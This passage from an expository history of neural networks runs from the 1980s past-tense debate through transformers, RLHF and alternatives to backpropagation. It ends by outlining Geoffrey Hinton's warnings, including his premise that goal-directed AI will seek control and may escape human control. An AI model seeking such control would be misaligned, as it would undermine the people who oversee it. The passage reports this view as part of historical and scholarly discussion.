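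The code also represented only a word's sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a model that receives the same input for both has no basis for choosing between them. This objection applies to any model that produces the sound of the past tense from the sound of the verb alone, whether or not it uses triples.

Pinker and Prince then examined the training schedule. The share of regular verbs rose from 20 per cent in the first phase to 80 per cent in the second, and the model's errors began exactly when the mixture changed. Rumelhart and McClelland justified the change by arguing that children learn the most common verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows suddenly. Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before their errors began.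 In the speech the children heard, irregular verbs occurred several times as often as regular ones.

This is their strongest point about development because it tests the model's central assumption against real children, but it does not establish their own explanation. They suggested that children's ability to form rules might mature later, or that children might not yet have worked out which past tense belongs to which verb. They did not test either idea in a model as explicit as the one they criticised. They also sketched a simple program that proposes rules, strengthens them with use and lets them compete. Such a program could also make errors like "speaked", so these errors alone do not favour networks over rules.

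Third, they criticized the model's answers to new verbs. Some were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "typeded" for "typed". For six ordinary verbs, including "jump" and "pump", the model gave no answer strong enough to count.

The two sides scored these answers differently. Rumelhart and McClelland set aside the six verbs for which the model gave no answer and counted 60 correct out of 66. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, because they included those six verbs and 12 others for which the model gave both the correct form and a wrong one. Even if answers that included the correct form are accepted, the model failed on 12 of the 72 regular verbs, which is much worse than an adult would do.

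Pinker and Prince thought the model produced no past tense for some verbs because it had no way to represent "any stem". A rule such as "add -ed to the stem" applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like. The model had only connections between particular sound features, so it could fail on a verb that shared too few of them with its training verbs. Marcus (2003) calls statements like the -ed rule "relations between variables" and compares them to algebraic equations, because they hold whatever the variable stands for.

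### Later verb models

Many of these objections apply to this one model, not to networks in general. Other researchers soon used backpropagation to train verb networks with hidden units and codes that kept the sounds in order. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed in 1991 that a network could temporarily start getting some irregular verbs wrong even when its training verbs never changed. In 1993 they enlarged the vocabulary gradually instead of in one jump. So the sudden change from 20 to 80 per cent was not necessary to produce child-like errors.

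Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with a modern network that reads a verb one sound at a time and produces its past tense the same way. It learned almost all its training verbs and gave the correct form for nearly all new regular ones. This answered the objection about strange outputs but did not show that the network worked as people do. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, compared such networks' responses to invented verbs with people's. Networks trained from different starting weights behaved differently, and even their combined answers matched people's less closely than an older rule-based model's did.

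Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and concluded that it was unclear who had won the dispute. They thought the model's core ideas had nonetheless changed the study of language by turning attention to how learners use statistical patterns. Connectionists also have some reason to claim progress in producing past-tense forms, because no one had given the better networks a rule for adding "-ed". It is harder to say whether such a network has learned something equivalent to a rule.

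### "John loves Mary"

The same issue of the journal *Cognition* carried a broader attack, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper is about thought in general, and its best-known argument would apply even if every verb model worked perfectly.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. A tourist who memorises sentences from a phrase book might know one of these sentences without being able to form the other, but anyone who speaks the language can form both.

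They argued that this could be explained if thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are. Both thoughts would then use the same three parts in different positions, and a mind that could put the parts together in one order could also do so in the other. Symbolic AI represents thoughts this way, so systematicity follows from its design.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then argued that connectionist networks have no such parts. If one unit stands for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", a network can have the first unit without the second. If there are separate units for John, Mary and loving, the same three are on for both sentences, so the active units don't show who loves whom. A designer could add units or connections to fix this, but nothing about networks requires it.

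Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could not explain systematicity unless it used structured symbols. But such a network would only be a way of building a symbolic system, which psychologists could study without worrying about the network underneath.

The first premise is plausible for short sentences, but people are not perfectly systematic. Most readers understand "the rat the cat chased died" but not "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", which repeats the same construction. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this is a limit of memory. The third premise was easier to dispute because it depends on what distributed representations can do.

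Paul Smolensky, a member of the San Diego group, developed a way to include roles in a distributed representation. For example, John could be the pair (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), with the role of lover also (1, 0) and the role of beloved (0, 1). Multiplying each number for a person by each number for that person's role gives a grid of four numbers, with a row for each person and a column for each role. Adding the grid for John as lover to the grid for Mary as beloved represents "John loves Mary".

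| | John loves Mary: lover | John loves Mary: beloved | Mary loves John: lover | Mary loves John: beloved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns made from the same parts. With longer lists of numbers, each person and role can be spread over many units. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this showed only that a network could be systematic. They argued that it did not explain why human minds always are, since someone could just as well build a network that was not systematic.

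### Elman's prediction network

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman of the University of California, San Diego, trained a network to predict the next word and looked at what it had learned, instead of designing a representation for sentences himself. Developers later trained the models behind ChatGPT on the same basic prediction task.

Elman's network takes in one word at a time. After each word, it copies the values of its hidden units into context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next word. The hidden units therefore respond to both the current word and what came before it, so the same words in a different order can produce a different state. Backpropagation trains the weights by comparing the network's prediction of the next word with the actual one.

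Elman made up 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He joined them into one long sequence with no markers between them. Every word had its own input unit, so the inputs did not show which words were alike, as in the family-tree network.

Nobody could predict the next word exactly, because several words could follow "woman smash". The network could at best give higher values to words for things that can break, and to do that it had to treat words that occur in similar places alike. When Elman averaged the hidden units' values for each word and grouped similar averages together, nouns separated from verbs. Among the nouns, living things separated from objects, and people from animals. Without training the network further, he then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and its hidden pattern was close to that of "man".

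The experiment answered part of the case against networks by showing that a network could learn categories such as noun and verb from word order alone, without labels, and apply them to a word that was not in its training data. It did not settle the question of systematicity, because the sentences were very short and came from a few fixed templates, so the network never had to combine familiar parts into new kinds of sentence.

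### The objections and today's language models

Large language models have made the objections about encoding largely obsolete. They process pieces of text in order, so "albal" and "albalbal" pose no special difficulty, and they can use the surrounding words to choose between "rang" and "wrung". They also put invented verbs into the past tense without trouble, and their outputs do not have the faults Pinker and Prince found in 1988.

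Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. Some adjective endings follow a regular pattern, as in "available" and "availability", while others vary between "-ity" and "-ness". The team compared GPT-J's choices for invented adjectives with those of two simpler models, one that applied rules and one that relied on similarity to stored words. Both models matched GPT-J equally well on regular endings, but the similarity model matched it much better on variable ones. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words appeared in its training text, even for regular endings.

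That result favours the view that a network can appear to follow a rule without containing one, at least for one model and one part of English. It does not show that people work in the same way. Pinker and Prince's objection to the training schedule has, if anything, grown stronger as an argument about children. A child hears tens of millions of words, while developers train large models on trillions, so a model's success does not show that a child could learn the same things by the same method.

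Systematicity is still in dispute. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave recurrent networks simple commands to translate into actions. A network that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, each of which required it to combine new words. It then did about as well as people on new examples of this kind, but it still failed when the correct answers were longer than those in its training.

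Two papers from 2025 draw opposite lessons. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Tim Woydt, Moritz Willig and colleagues argue that the 2023 method works only under narrow conditions and that no network has yet learned to combine parts systematically as people do. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug find that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations if the networks are large enough and their training covers enough of the possible combinations. They also prove that the number of units needed grows only in proportion to the number of basic parts, although the number of combinations grows much faster.

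These findings are compatible because the papers use different standards. Redhardt and colleagues show that networks can acquire the ability from suitable training. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an architecture that guarantees it, whereas these networks acquire it only if their training covers enough combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks without built-in symbols could not handle "Mary loves John" as readily as "John loves Mary" now looks wrong as a prediction about what networks can do. But no one has yet explained, as they demanded, why people are systematic after far less training.

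## From handwritten digits to ChatGPT

Elman made up the sentences for his experiment, and most of the examples researchers had used to test backpropagation by the late 1980s were just as artificial. Yann LeCun applied the method to a practical task, reading the numeric zip codes in American postal addresses. After his doctorate in Paris, he spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, and in 1988 he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he and six colleagues built the zip code network.

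### The zip-code network

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Of the 9,298 digits, they used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. A program scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels, and the network had ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

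If every hidden unit takes input from the whole image, the network has to learn to detect a vertical stroke separately in every place where one might occur. LeCun's group avoided this with the method that Rumelhart and colleagues had used to tell a T from a C. Each unit in the first hidden layer took input from only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 64 such units, covering different patches, shared the same 25 weights. Researchers call such a set of units a feature map because its outputs show where in the image a feature occurs.

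For example, suppose each unit takes input from two neighbouring pixels in a one-dimensional image, with a weight of −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, the three units output 0, 1 and 0, so the middle one detects the edge. If the edge moves, the response moves with it, without any change to the weights.

Backpropagation needs almost no change to handle shared weights. The program computes a slope for every connection as usual, then adds the slopes of all connections that share a weight and changes that weight according to the total.

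The network had 12 feature maps in its first hidden layer and 12 smaller ones in its second. Each unit in the second layer took input from patches of eight first-layer maps, so it could respond to combinations of features. A layer of 30 ordinary hidden units came next, followed by the outputs. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, counting biases.

Training took 23 passes and three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misclassified 10 of the training digits (0.14 per cent) and 102 of the test digits (5.0 per cent). When the researchers rejected the most doubtful 12.1 per cent of the test digits, the network misclassified 1 per cent of the rest. This figure is optimistic because they chose the cut-off for rejection using the same test digits. Most of the mistakes occurred because postal contractors had separated the digits badly at an earlier stage.

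The group also trained a network with one layer of 40 hidden units that each took the whole image as input. It had 10,690 weights, slightly more than the other network, but did worse, getting 8.1 per cent of the test digits wrong. The other network's better result therefore came from how its weights were arranged.

In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), the same seven researchers described a network with only 2,578 separate weights, made by pruning a larger one. Its error rate was 3.4 per cent, but 700 of its 2,707 test digits were printed, and it got all of those right. The error rate on the handwritten digits alone works out at about 4.6 per cent.

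These experiments also eased the worry that learning would become too slow as networks grew. The zip-code network was far larger than the family-tree network but needed only 23 passes. LeCun's group thought this was partly because real data are repetitive, so each pass contains many similar examples. They changed the weights after every digit instead of at the end of each pass, so the network could benefit from the repetition immediately.

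Bell Labs later built cheque readers on the same principle. By 1998, when LeCun, Bottou and colleagues published *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, banks were using one to read several million cheques a day.

### Why interest fell in the 1990s

Part of the competition came from the same laboratory. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, who had worked on the zip-code network, published a new kind of classifier with Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik that became known as the support vector machine. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. It can draw curved boundaries by comparing examples as if it had computed many extra features from each one, using a mathematical shortcut that avoids computing them.

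The search for this boundary has no poor local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network's answer depended on its starting weights, and its user had to choose the number of layers, the number of units and the step size, mostly by trial and error. On the standard digit test of 1998, the best support vector machine and LeCun's best single network each misclassified about 0.8 per cent of the digits. Many researchers saw little reason to prefer neural networks, which were harder to use and analyse.

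A large network could do better only with many examples and a fast computer. The standard digit set had 60,000 training images, and few other tasks had as many labelled examples. Training one small network took three days, so a researcher could try only a few designs in a month.

Adding layers brought a further problem, because the error signals became too small on their way down.

### Gradients that vanish

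Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every hidden unit by the slope of the logistic function, y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25.

In a chain of single units joined by weights of 1, each layer cuts the signal to a quarter or less. After five layers at most 1/1,024 of it is left, and after ten less than a millionth. The loss can be greater, because a unit with an output of 0.9 has a slope of only 0.09 and so cuts the signal to 9%.

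Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem. A weight of 4 would balance a slope of 0.25, but it tends to push the next unit's output towards 0 or 1, where the slope is much smaller. If the weight times the slope stays above 1, the signal grows instead. At 1.5 per layer, it becomes about 600 million times as large after 50 layers. In a real network, each unit receives the sum of signals from many paths, but that sum still tends to shrink or grow with depth.

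As a result, the lower layers hardly change while the upper layers learn to use features that are still nearly random. Increasing the step size for the whole network makes the upper layers unstable. The problem is especially serious in recurrent networks such as Elman's, where each time step acts as another layer. For the network to learn that a word depends on one 20 words earlier, the error signal has to pass back through 20 layers.

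Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's at the Technical University of Munich, analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. Schmidhuber argues in *Deep Learning* (2019) that his Munich laboratory published many of the ideas behind the later boom within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an analysis similar to Hochreiter's in English in 1994. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed long short-term memory (LSTM) as a remedy. An LSTM network has memory cells that carry their values from one step to the next with a fixed weight of 1, so an error signal can pass back through a cell without shrinking. Other units learn when to write to the cell and when to read from it.

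### Bengio's language model

Bengio moved to the University of Montreal after working with LeCun at Bell Labs. In 2003 he published *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* with Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin. Their network predicted the next word of ordinary text from the previous few words, using the kind of learned features that Hinton had found in the family-tree network. They cited Hinton's 1986 paper as a source of the idea.

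Most language models of the time counted how often short sequences of words occurred. A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows more than 10²¹ five-word sequences, so almost any sequence in a new text is missing from the counts. Someone who has read "the cat slept in the kitchen" also expects sentences like "the dog slept in the hall", but a table of counts treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated.

Bengio's network gave every word a vector, which here is just a list of 30 to 100 numbers. The program looked up the vectors for up to five preceding words, joined them into one long list and fed this to a layer of hidden units. Above these was one output unit for each word in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turned the outputs z into probabilities that add up to 1:

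p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The error for each prediction was −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The error was 0 if p was 1, and about 1.39 if p was 0.25. Backpropagation passed the error down to the word vectors and adjusted them along with the other weights. Words that occurred in similar places got similar vectors, so what the network learned about one also applied to the others.

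The family-tree network already had vectors like these among its weights. Each person's input unit had six weights leading to the first hidden layer, and only one person's unit was on at a time, so those six weights were in effect that person's vector.

On about a million words of mixed American English, the best counting model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 312 equally likely words. Bengio's network reduced this number to 252. On 14 million words of news reports the improvement was smaller, from 117 to 109, and five passes through the text took about three weeks on 40 processors. Counting the same text took far less time, so most practical systems continued to use counting models for years.

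### The image contest of 2012

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had meanwhile built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by online workers. From 2010 researchers competed to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among an entry's five best guesses. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the competition using neural networks. Their entry got 15.3 per cent wrong, while the next best, which relied on features that people had designed, got 26.2 per cent wrong. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network got about 18 per cent wrong and would still have won.

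The network was recognisably a descendant of LeCun's. It had five layers with feature maps and three ordinary layers, all trained together by backpropagation. But it had about 60 million weights, some 6,000 times as many as the zip-code network, and it was trained on 165 times as many images, each containing almost 600 times as many numbers. Training took five or six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games. These chips suited the task because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and most of the work in training a network consists of multiplications that do not depend on one another's results.

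Krizhevsky's units also had a simpler output function, passing on their total input if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of this function is 1 for any active unit, so the product of many such slopes does not shrink. In one of the team's tests, a network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with S-shaped units. To keep the network from memorising its examples, the team also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers at each training step.

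The layer-by-layer method of 2006 had already revived interest in deep networks, but the 2012 network did not need it. Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory had combined these parts earlier. They had trained deep networks with feature maps on GPUs, using plain backpropagation, and had set records on digits, Chinese characters and traffic signs. They wrote that the same training would take weeks, months or even years on ordinary processors. ImageNet was a harder and more prominent test, and within a few years nearly all the leading groups in computer vision had switched to deep networks.

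In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained networks of up to 152 layers by adding each block's input to its output. A block that computes f(x) from its input x then outputs x + f(x), so its slope is 1 plus the slope of f. If the slope of f is 0.01 in each of 100 blocks, multiplying the blocks' slopes gives about 2.7. Without the added input, the product would be 0.01 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is practically zero. Schmidhuber's group had published a related design a few months earlier.

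### Attention and the transformer

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio were working on translation. The usual network read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single vector before translating it, which worked poorly for long sentences. Their network could instead use every word of the original while translating, and it learned how much weight to give each one, a mechanism known as attention.

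In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. They removed the recurrent connections and built a network, the transformer, mainly from attention and ordinary hidden layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes three vectors from the current one, using learned weights. They are a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it does the following:

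1. It multiplies that position's query by the key of each position it may look at, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score for each.
2. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key, and applies softmax, so that the results add up to 1.
3. It takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by these results.

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division, softmax gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first position supplies most of the new information. The scores are divided because very large ones would push softmax into its flat regions, where there is almost no slope for backpropagation to use.

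A transformer contains many such layers, each with several sets of queries, keys and values. After each attention step, the vectors pass through a layer of hidden units. The transformer also adds each layer's input to that layer's output, as He's networks did. When it predicts the next token, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

An LSTM has to process the first 999 words before it can process the thousandth. During training, a transformer processes all positions at once, which suits GPUs. Distant words also influence one another directly, so the error signal need not travel back through every word in between. The largest transformer in the 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat all earlier systems at translating English into German.

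### Scale and human preferences

Sutskever had by then co-founded OpenAI, where Alec Radford and others trained transformers on large amounts of text to predict the next token. Their first model, in 2018, had 117 million weights. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion and learned from about 300 billion tokens. It could translate, answer questions or write simple programs when given a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

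In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grow, which gave researchers a reason to keep building larger models. Doubling the number of weights lowered the error by about 5 per cent, as long as the model had enough text. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed that the big models had been getting too little text. Their model with 70 billion weights did better than one with 280 billion because it had learned from more than four times as many tokens.

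A model that continues text well is not automatically helpful, since a question on the internet may be followed by more questions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in 2022. Hired workers first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The workers then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network to give each answer a score r that agreed with the rankings. Its estimate of the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

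p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which is the logistic function of the 1980s again. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that it produced answers with higher scores. Backpropagation supplied the slopes at every stage. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training it by nearly the same method. Since 2024 developers have added more reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

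### The family-tree network and a modern language model

Companies publish few details about the leading commercial models, so the right-hand column of the table describes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta documented thoroughly in 2024. It is no longer among the best models, but newer ones follow the same general design. Many of them, however, use only some of their weights for each token.

| | Family-tree network, 1986 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 |
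|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the person who completes a fact | Predict the next token of a text |
| Input coding | One unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships | One entry for each of about 128,000 tokens |
| Learned vectors | 6 numbers for each person or relationship | 16,384 numbers for each token |
| Error measure | Squared difference | −ln of the correct token's probability |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum and weight decay | AdamW |
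| Weights | 576, plus biases | 405 billion |
| Data | 100 facts, 1,500 times each | About 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Hardware | One computer | Up to 16,000 GPUs |
| Arithmetic operations in training | About 5 × 10⁸ | About 4 × 10²⁵ |

The estimates in the last row are based on six operations per weight per example for both networks (three multiplications, each with an addition). The estimate for Llama agrees with the figure Meta published. Llama needed about 70 quadrillion times as much arithmetic as the family-tree network.

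Both networks turn arbitrary labels into vectors whose values are learned in training. They learn by filling in something missing, and backpropagation trains their layers of nonlinear units. AdamW, the optimiser, still uses momentum and weight decay. Its main addition is to track the typical size of each weight's slopes and divide that weight's updates by it, so that every weight gets a suitable step size.

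Researchers in the 1980s had no way to train networks with dozens of layers, no attention mechanism to relate distant words, no huge collections of digital text, and no chips that could process such collections. The family-tree network also answered each question separately, whereas a language model uses everything earlier in its text. Hinton's description of the small network as a forerunner is fair because Bengio's paper documents the connection, but adding units alone could not have turned it into ChatGPT.

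### How much the 1980s contributed

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep neural networks. The citation listed backpropagation first among Hinton's achievements, followed by Boltzmann machines and the 2012 network. It credited LeCun with feature-map networks and Bengio with word vectors and attention, among other things. Because it puts backpropagation first, the Turing citation is a better guide than the Nobel committee's to which of Hinton's early work led to ChatGPT.

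There is a good argument that others deserve more of the credit. The procedure for computing slopes hardly changed between 1986 and 2012, so it cannot explain why results improved so much around 2012 and not in 1995. Data, chips and network designs did change. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), a talk to chip engineers, LeCun himself showed a slide that read "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware".

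In 2022 a programmer rebuilt the zip-code network, using digits from a later collection because the original ones seemed to be lost. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days in 1989, and the network got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong. Later techniques, including a better error measure, dropout and slightly shifted copies of the images, reduced the errors to 32, though training took longer. Seven times as much data, without those techniques, lowered the error rate from 4.1 to 2.7 per cent. Using both lowered it to about 1.2 per cent.

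On this task, later techniques helped more than extra data did. But researchers found those techniques by running many experiments, which would have been impractical if each had taken three days. The task is also very small. A modern language model would be useless without its training data, and nobody could train it without modern chips, whatever techniques they used.

These contributions multiply one another, so credit can't sensibly be divided among them by percentage. A more informative measure is which parts developers have been able to replace. They have changed the output functions, the error measure, the optimiser, the hardware and the arrangement of the layers, in some cases several times, but they still compute the slopes by backpropagation and let the network learn its own vectors. Those two ideas can fairly be called foundational. The word fits the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann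 machine less well, because today's language models use neither. The case for backpropagation would be weaker if another method could do the same job, and researchers have long been looking for one.

### Attempts to replace backpropagation

Besides its poor fit with the brain, backpropagation has practical drawbacks. The computer has to keep every layer's outputs in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Every step of the computation must have a usable slope. The method also requires an exact description of what each unit computes, which is difficult to obtain for analogue chips because their components vary.

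In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on false ("negative") data. For example, positive data might be an image of a 7 with the label 7 written into its corner, and negative data the same image with the label 4. Each layer has its own training objective, which is high "goodness" on positive data and low goodness on negative data. Goodness is usually the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, so if two units output 2 and 1, the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 3, the difference is 2, and the logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.88 that the data are positive.

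Each layer adjusts its own weights to improve this judgement, so no error signal passes between layers. A layer scales its outputs to a standard length before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could read the goodness directly from them and would learn nothing new. The two kinds of data resemble the wake and sleep phases of the Boltzmann machine, but forward-forward does not require the network to reach equilibrium.

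Hinton's version did nearly as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) puts its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, at about 59 per cent, roughly 35 percentage points below good networks trained by backpropagation. Others have since improved the method, and *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) reports the first successful use of it on ImageNet.

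Chen built a stronger version of forward-forward that reached about 91 per cent on CIFAR-10, and compared it with a network of the same design trained by backpropagation. Backpropagation was ahead by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 points on a similar set with 100 categories. On larger photographs in 100 categories, forward-forward got 49.4 per cent right. A network trained by backpropagation had earlier reached 75.6 per cent, but it had a different design, so that gap is weaker evidence about the training method. Chen chose the best test result from each training run, which inflates the scores of both methods.

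The same experiments weaken the argument about memory. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes, backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes when it processed the images in small groups, and it handled 157 images a second. Chen's forward-forward program used 7.9 gigabytes and handled 138. A program that trained one layer at a time could use less memory, but on this card forward-forward had no advantage to offset its lower accuracy.

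*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why the gap grows with depth. All the layers learn at once, so each must adapt to inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. The layers' responses to different images also become more alike higher up, which leaves the upper layers with less to learn from. Backpropagation, by contrast, adjusts every layer to reduce the same final error. The paper's proof about changing inputs holds only near the starting weights and gives an upper limit on the resulting error, so it does not show that the error must occur. Training did level off in the experiment, however, as the theory suggests.

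Another approach is to change all the weights at once by small random amounts, measure whether the error rises or falls, and move the weights in the directions that reduced it. This needs only forward passes and works even for networks whose units have no usable slope. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it much faster by building the random changes from small tables of numbers, and compared up to a million variants of a network at each step. They trained a small language model from scratch this way, using only whole-number arithmetic.

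Their model predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained by backpropagation, but the transformer used plain gradient descent, which works badly for transformers, rather than an optimiser like AdamW. More promisingly, their method was competitive with a standard form of reinforcement learning when they trained existing language models to reason, although those models had already learned language by backpropagation.

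Training a large model from scratch is harder because the estimates get noisier as the number of weights grows. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the size of the noise. With d weights and n random directions, the average squared error of the estimated slopes, relative to the squared size of the true ones, is about

(d − 1) / n

For a million weights and 64 directions, this is more than 15,000. Averaging over many small steps removes some of the noise. But to keep the noise constant as the network grows, the number of directions has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and each direction needs forward passes, which also take more computation in a larger network. The computation per step therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, whereas with backpropagation it grows in direct proportion.

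Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by dividing a language model into separate networks, each of which learned from its own part of the text. For the same computing time, two half-size networks predicted text clearly better than one full-size network trained by random changes. Dividing the model meant, however, that the networks could not learn from one another. The study still used about 80,000 hours of GPU time, and its main models had 8.4 million weights, about a seventh as many as the image network of 2012.

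*EA4LLM* (2025) reports that a similar method steadily lowered the error in models of up to 32 billion weights and cut memory use to less than a quarter in the larger ones. These models are much bigger, but falling error does not show that they would perform as well as models trained by backpropagation. *EA4LLM* also notes that the method may learn less from each example.

As of October 2026, backpropagation remains the standard way to train large networks. Methods that avoid it may prove useful for adjusting trained models or for unusual chips, but none has produced a competitive language model from scratch.

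## Geoffrey Hinton's warnings since 2023

Hinton's search for a replacement for backpropagation helped change his mind about AI. When he proposed the forward-forward algorithm in December 2022, he hoped to train cheap analogue hardware that would need as little power as a brain. Each machine's weights would suit only its own slightly irregular components. Nobody could copy them to another machine, so whatever the machine had learned would be lost when it broke. Hinton called this mortal computation. Digital networks use far more energy, but their weights can be copied exactly. Within a few months, Hinton thought that this ability to copy weights might let machines overtake people.

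### What he feared before 2023

Until then Hinton had worried mainly about what people would do with AI. He told Lazarus, a journalist writing in the *Spectator*, that he loathed autonomous weapons and had left a job in the United States because of how its government funded AI. He also feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread false news. He had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI itself might wipe out humanity. In a book extract published by Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, remembers him as an "ebullient advocate for a maverick AI research program".

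Hinton had already discussed the danger in 2015 with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on superintelligence. Raffi Khatchadourian reported the conversation in *The New Yorker*. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, except for a baby and its mother. Both points are central to what he says today. But in 2015 he did not expect AI to match people before 2070, so the problem seemed remote.

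### The spring of 2023

Two language models made it seem much closer. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked Hinton. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For forty years he had thought artificial neural networks were poor imitations of the brain, but now he thought they might be a better form of intelligence. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech*, he called the change "a sudden flip".

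On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton was leaving Google, which had bought his company for $44 million ten years earlier. He was 75 and found it harder to remember the details that technical work requires. He also wanted to talk about safety without considering Google's business, which he told MIT Technology Review he could not do while Google paid him. He was not resigning in protest. According to Fortune (2023), he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and thought his praise would be more credible once he had left. But in 2025, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported that he was disappointed that Google had reversed its position on military uses of AI.

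### The argument in outline

Hinton usually makes his case in interviews and talks, a piece at a time. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Digital copies of a network can pool what each of them learns, and brains cannot.
2. Backpropagation may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses.
3. A system that has goals and can plan will try to gain control, because control helps with almost any goal.
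4. A less intelligent party rarely controls a more intelligent one.

Hinton expects AI to surpass people because it can pool knowledge and learn better than they can. His premises about control explain why he thinks that would be dangerous. He concludes that people may well lose control of AI and could die out as a result. He does not think this is certain, because a more intelligent system might still care about people.

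### Copies that pool what they learn

Suppose two copies of a network both have a weight of 0.50, and each processes different examples. Backpropagation gives one copy a slope of 0.30 for this weight and the other a slope of −0.10. The average is 0.10, so with a step size of 0.1 both copies lower the weight to 0.49. Each copy has now learned from examples that only the other processed. Developers train large models this way on thousands of chips at once.

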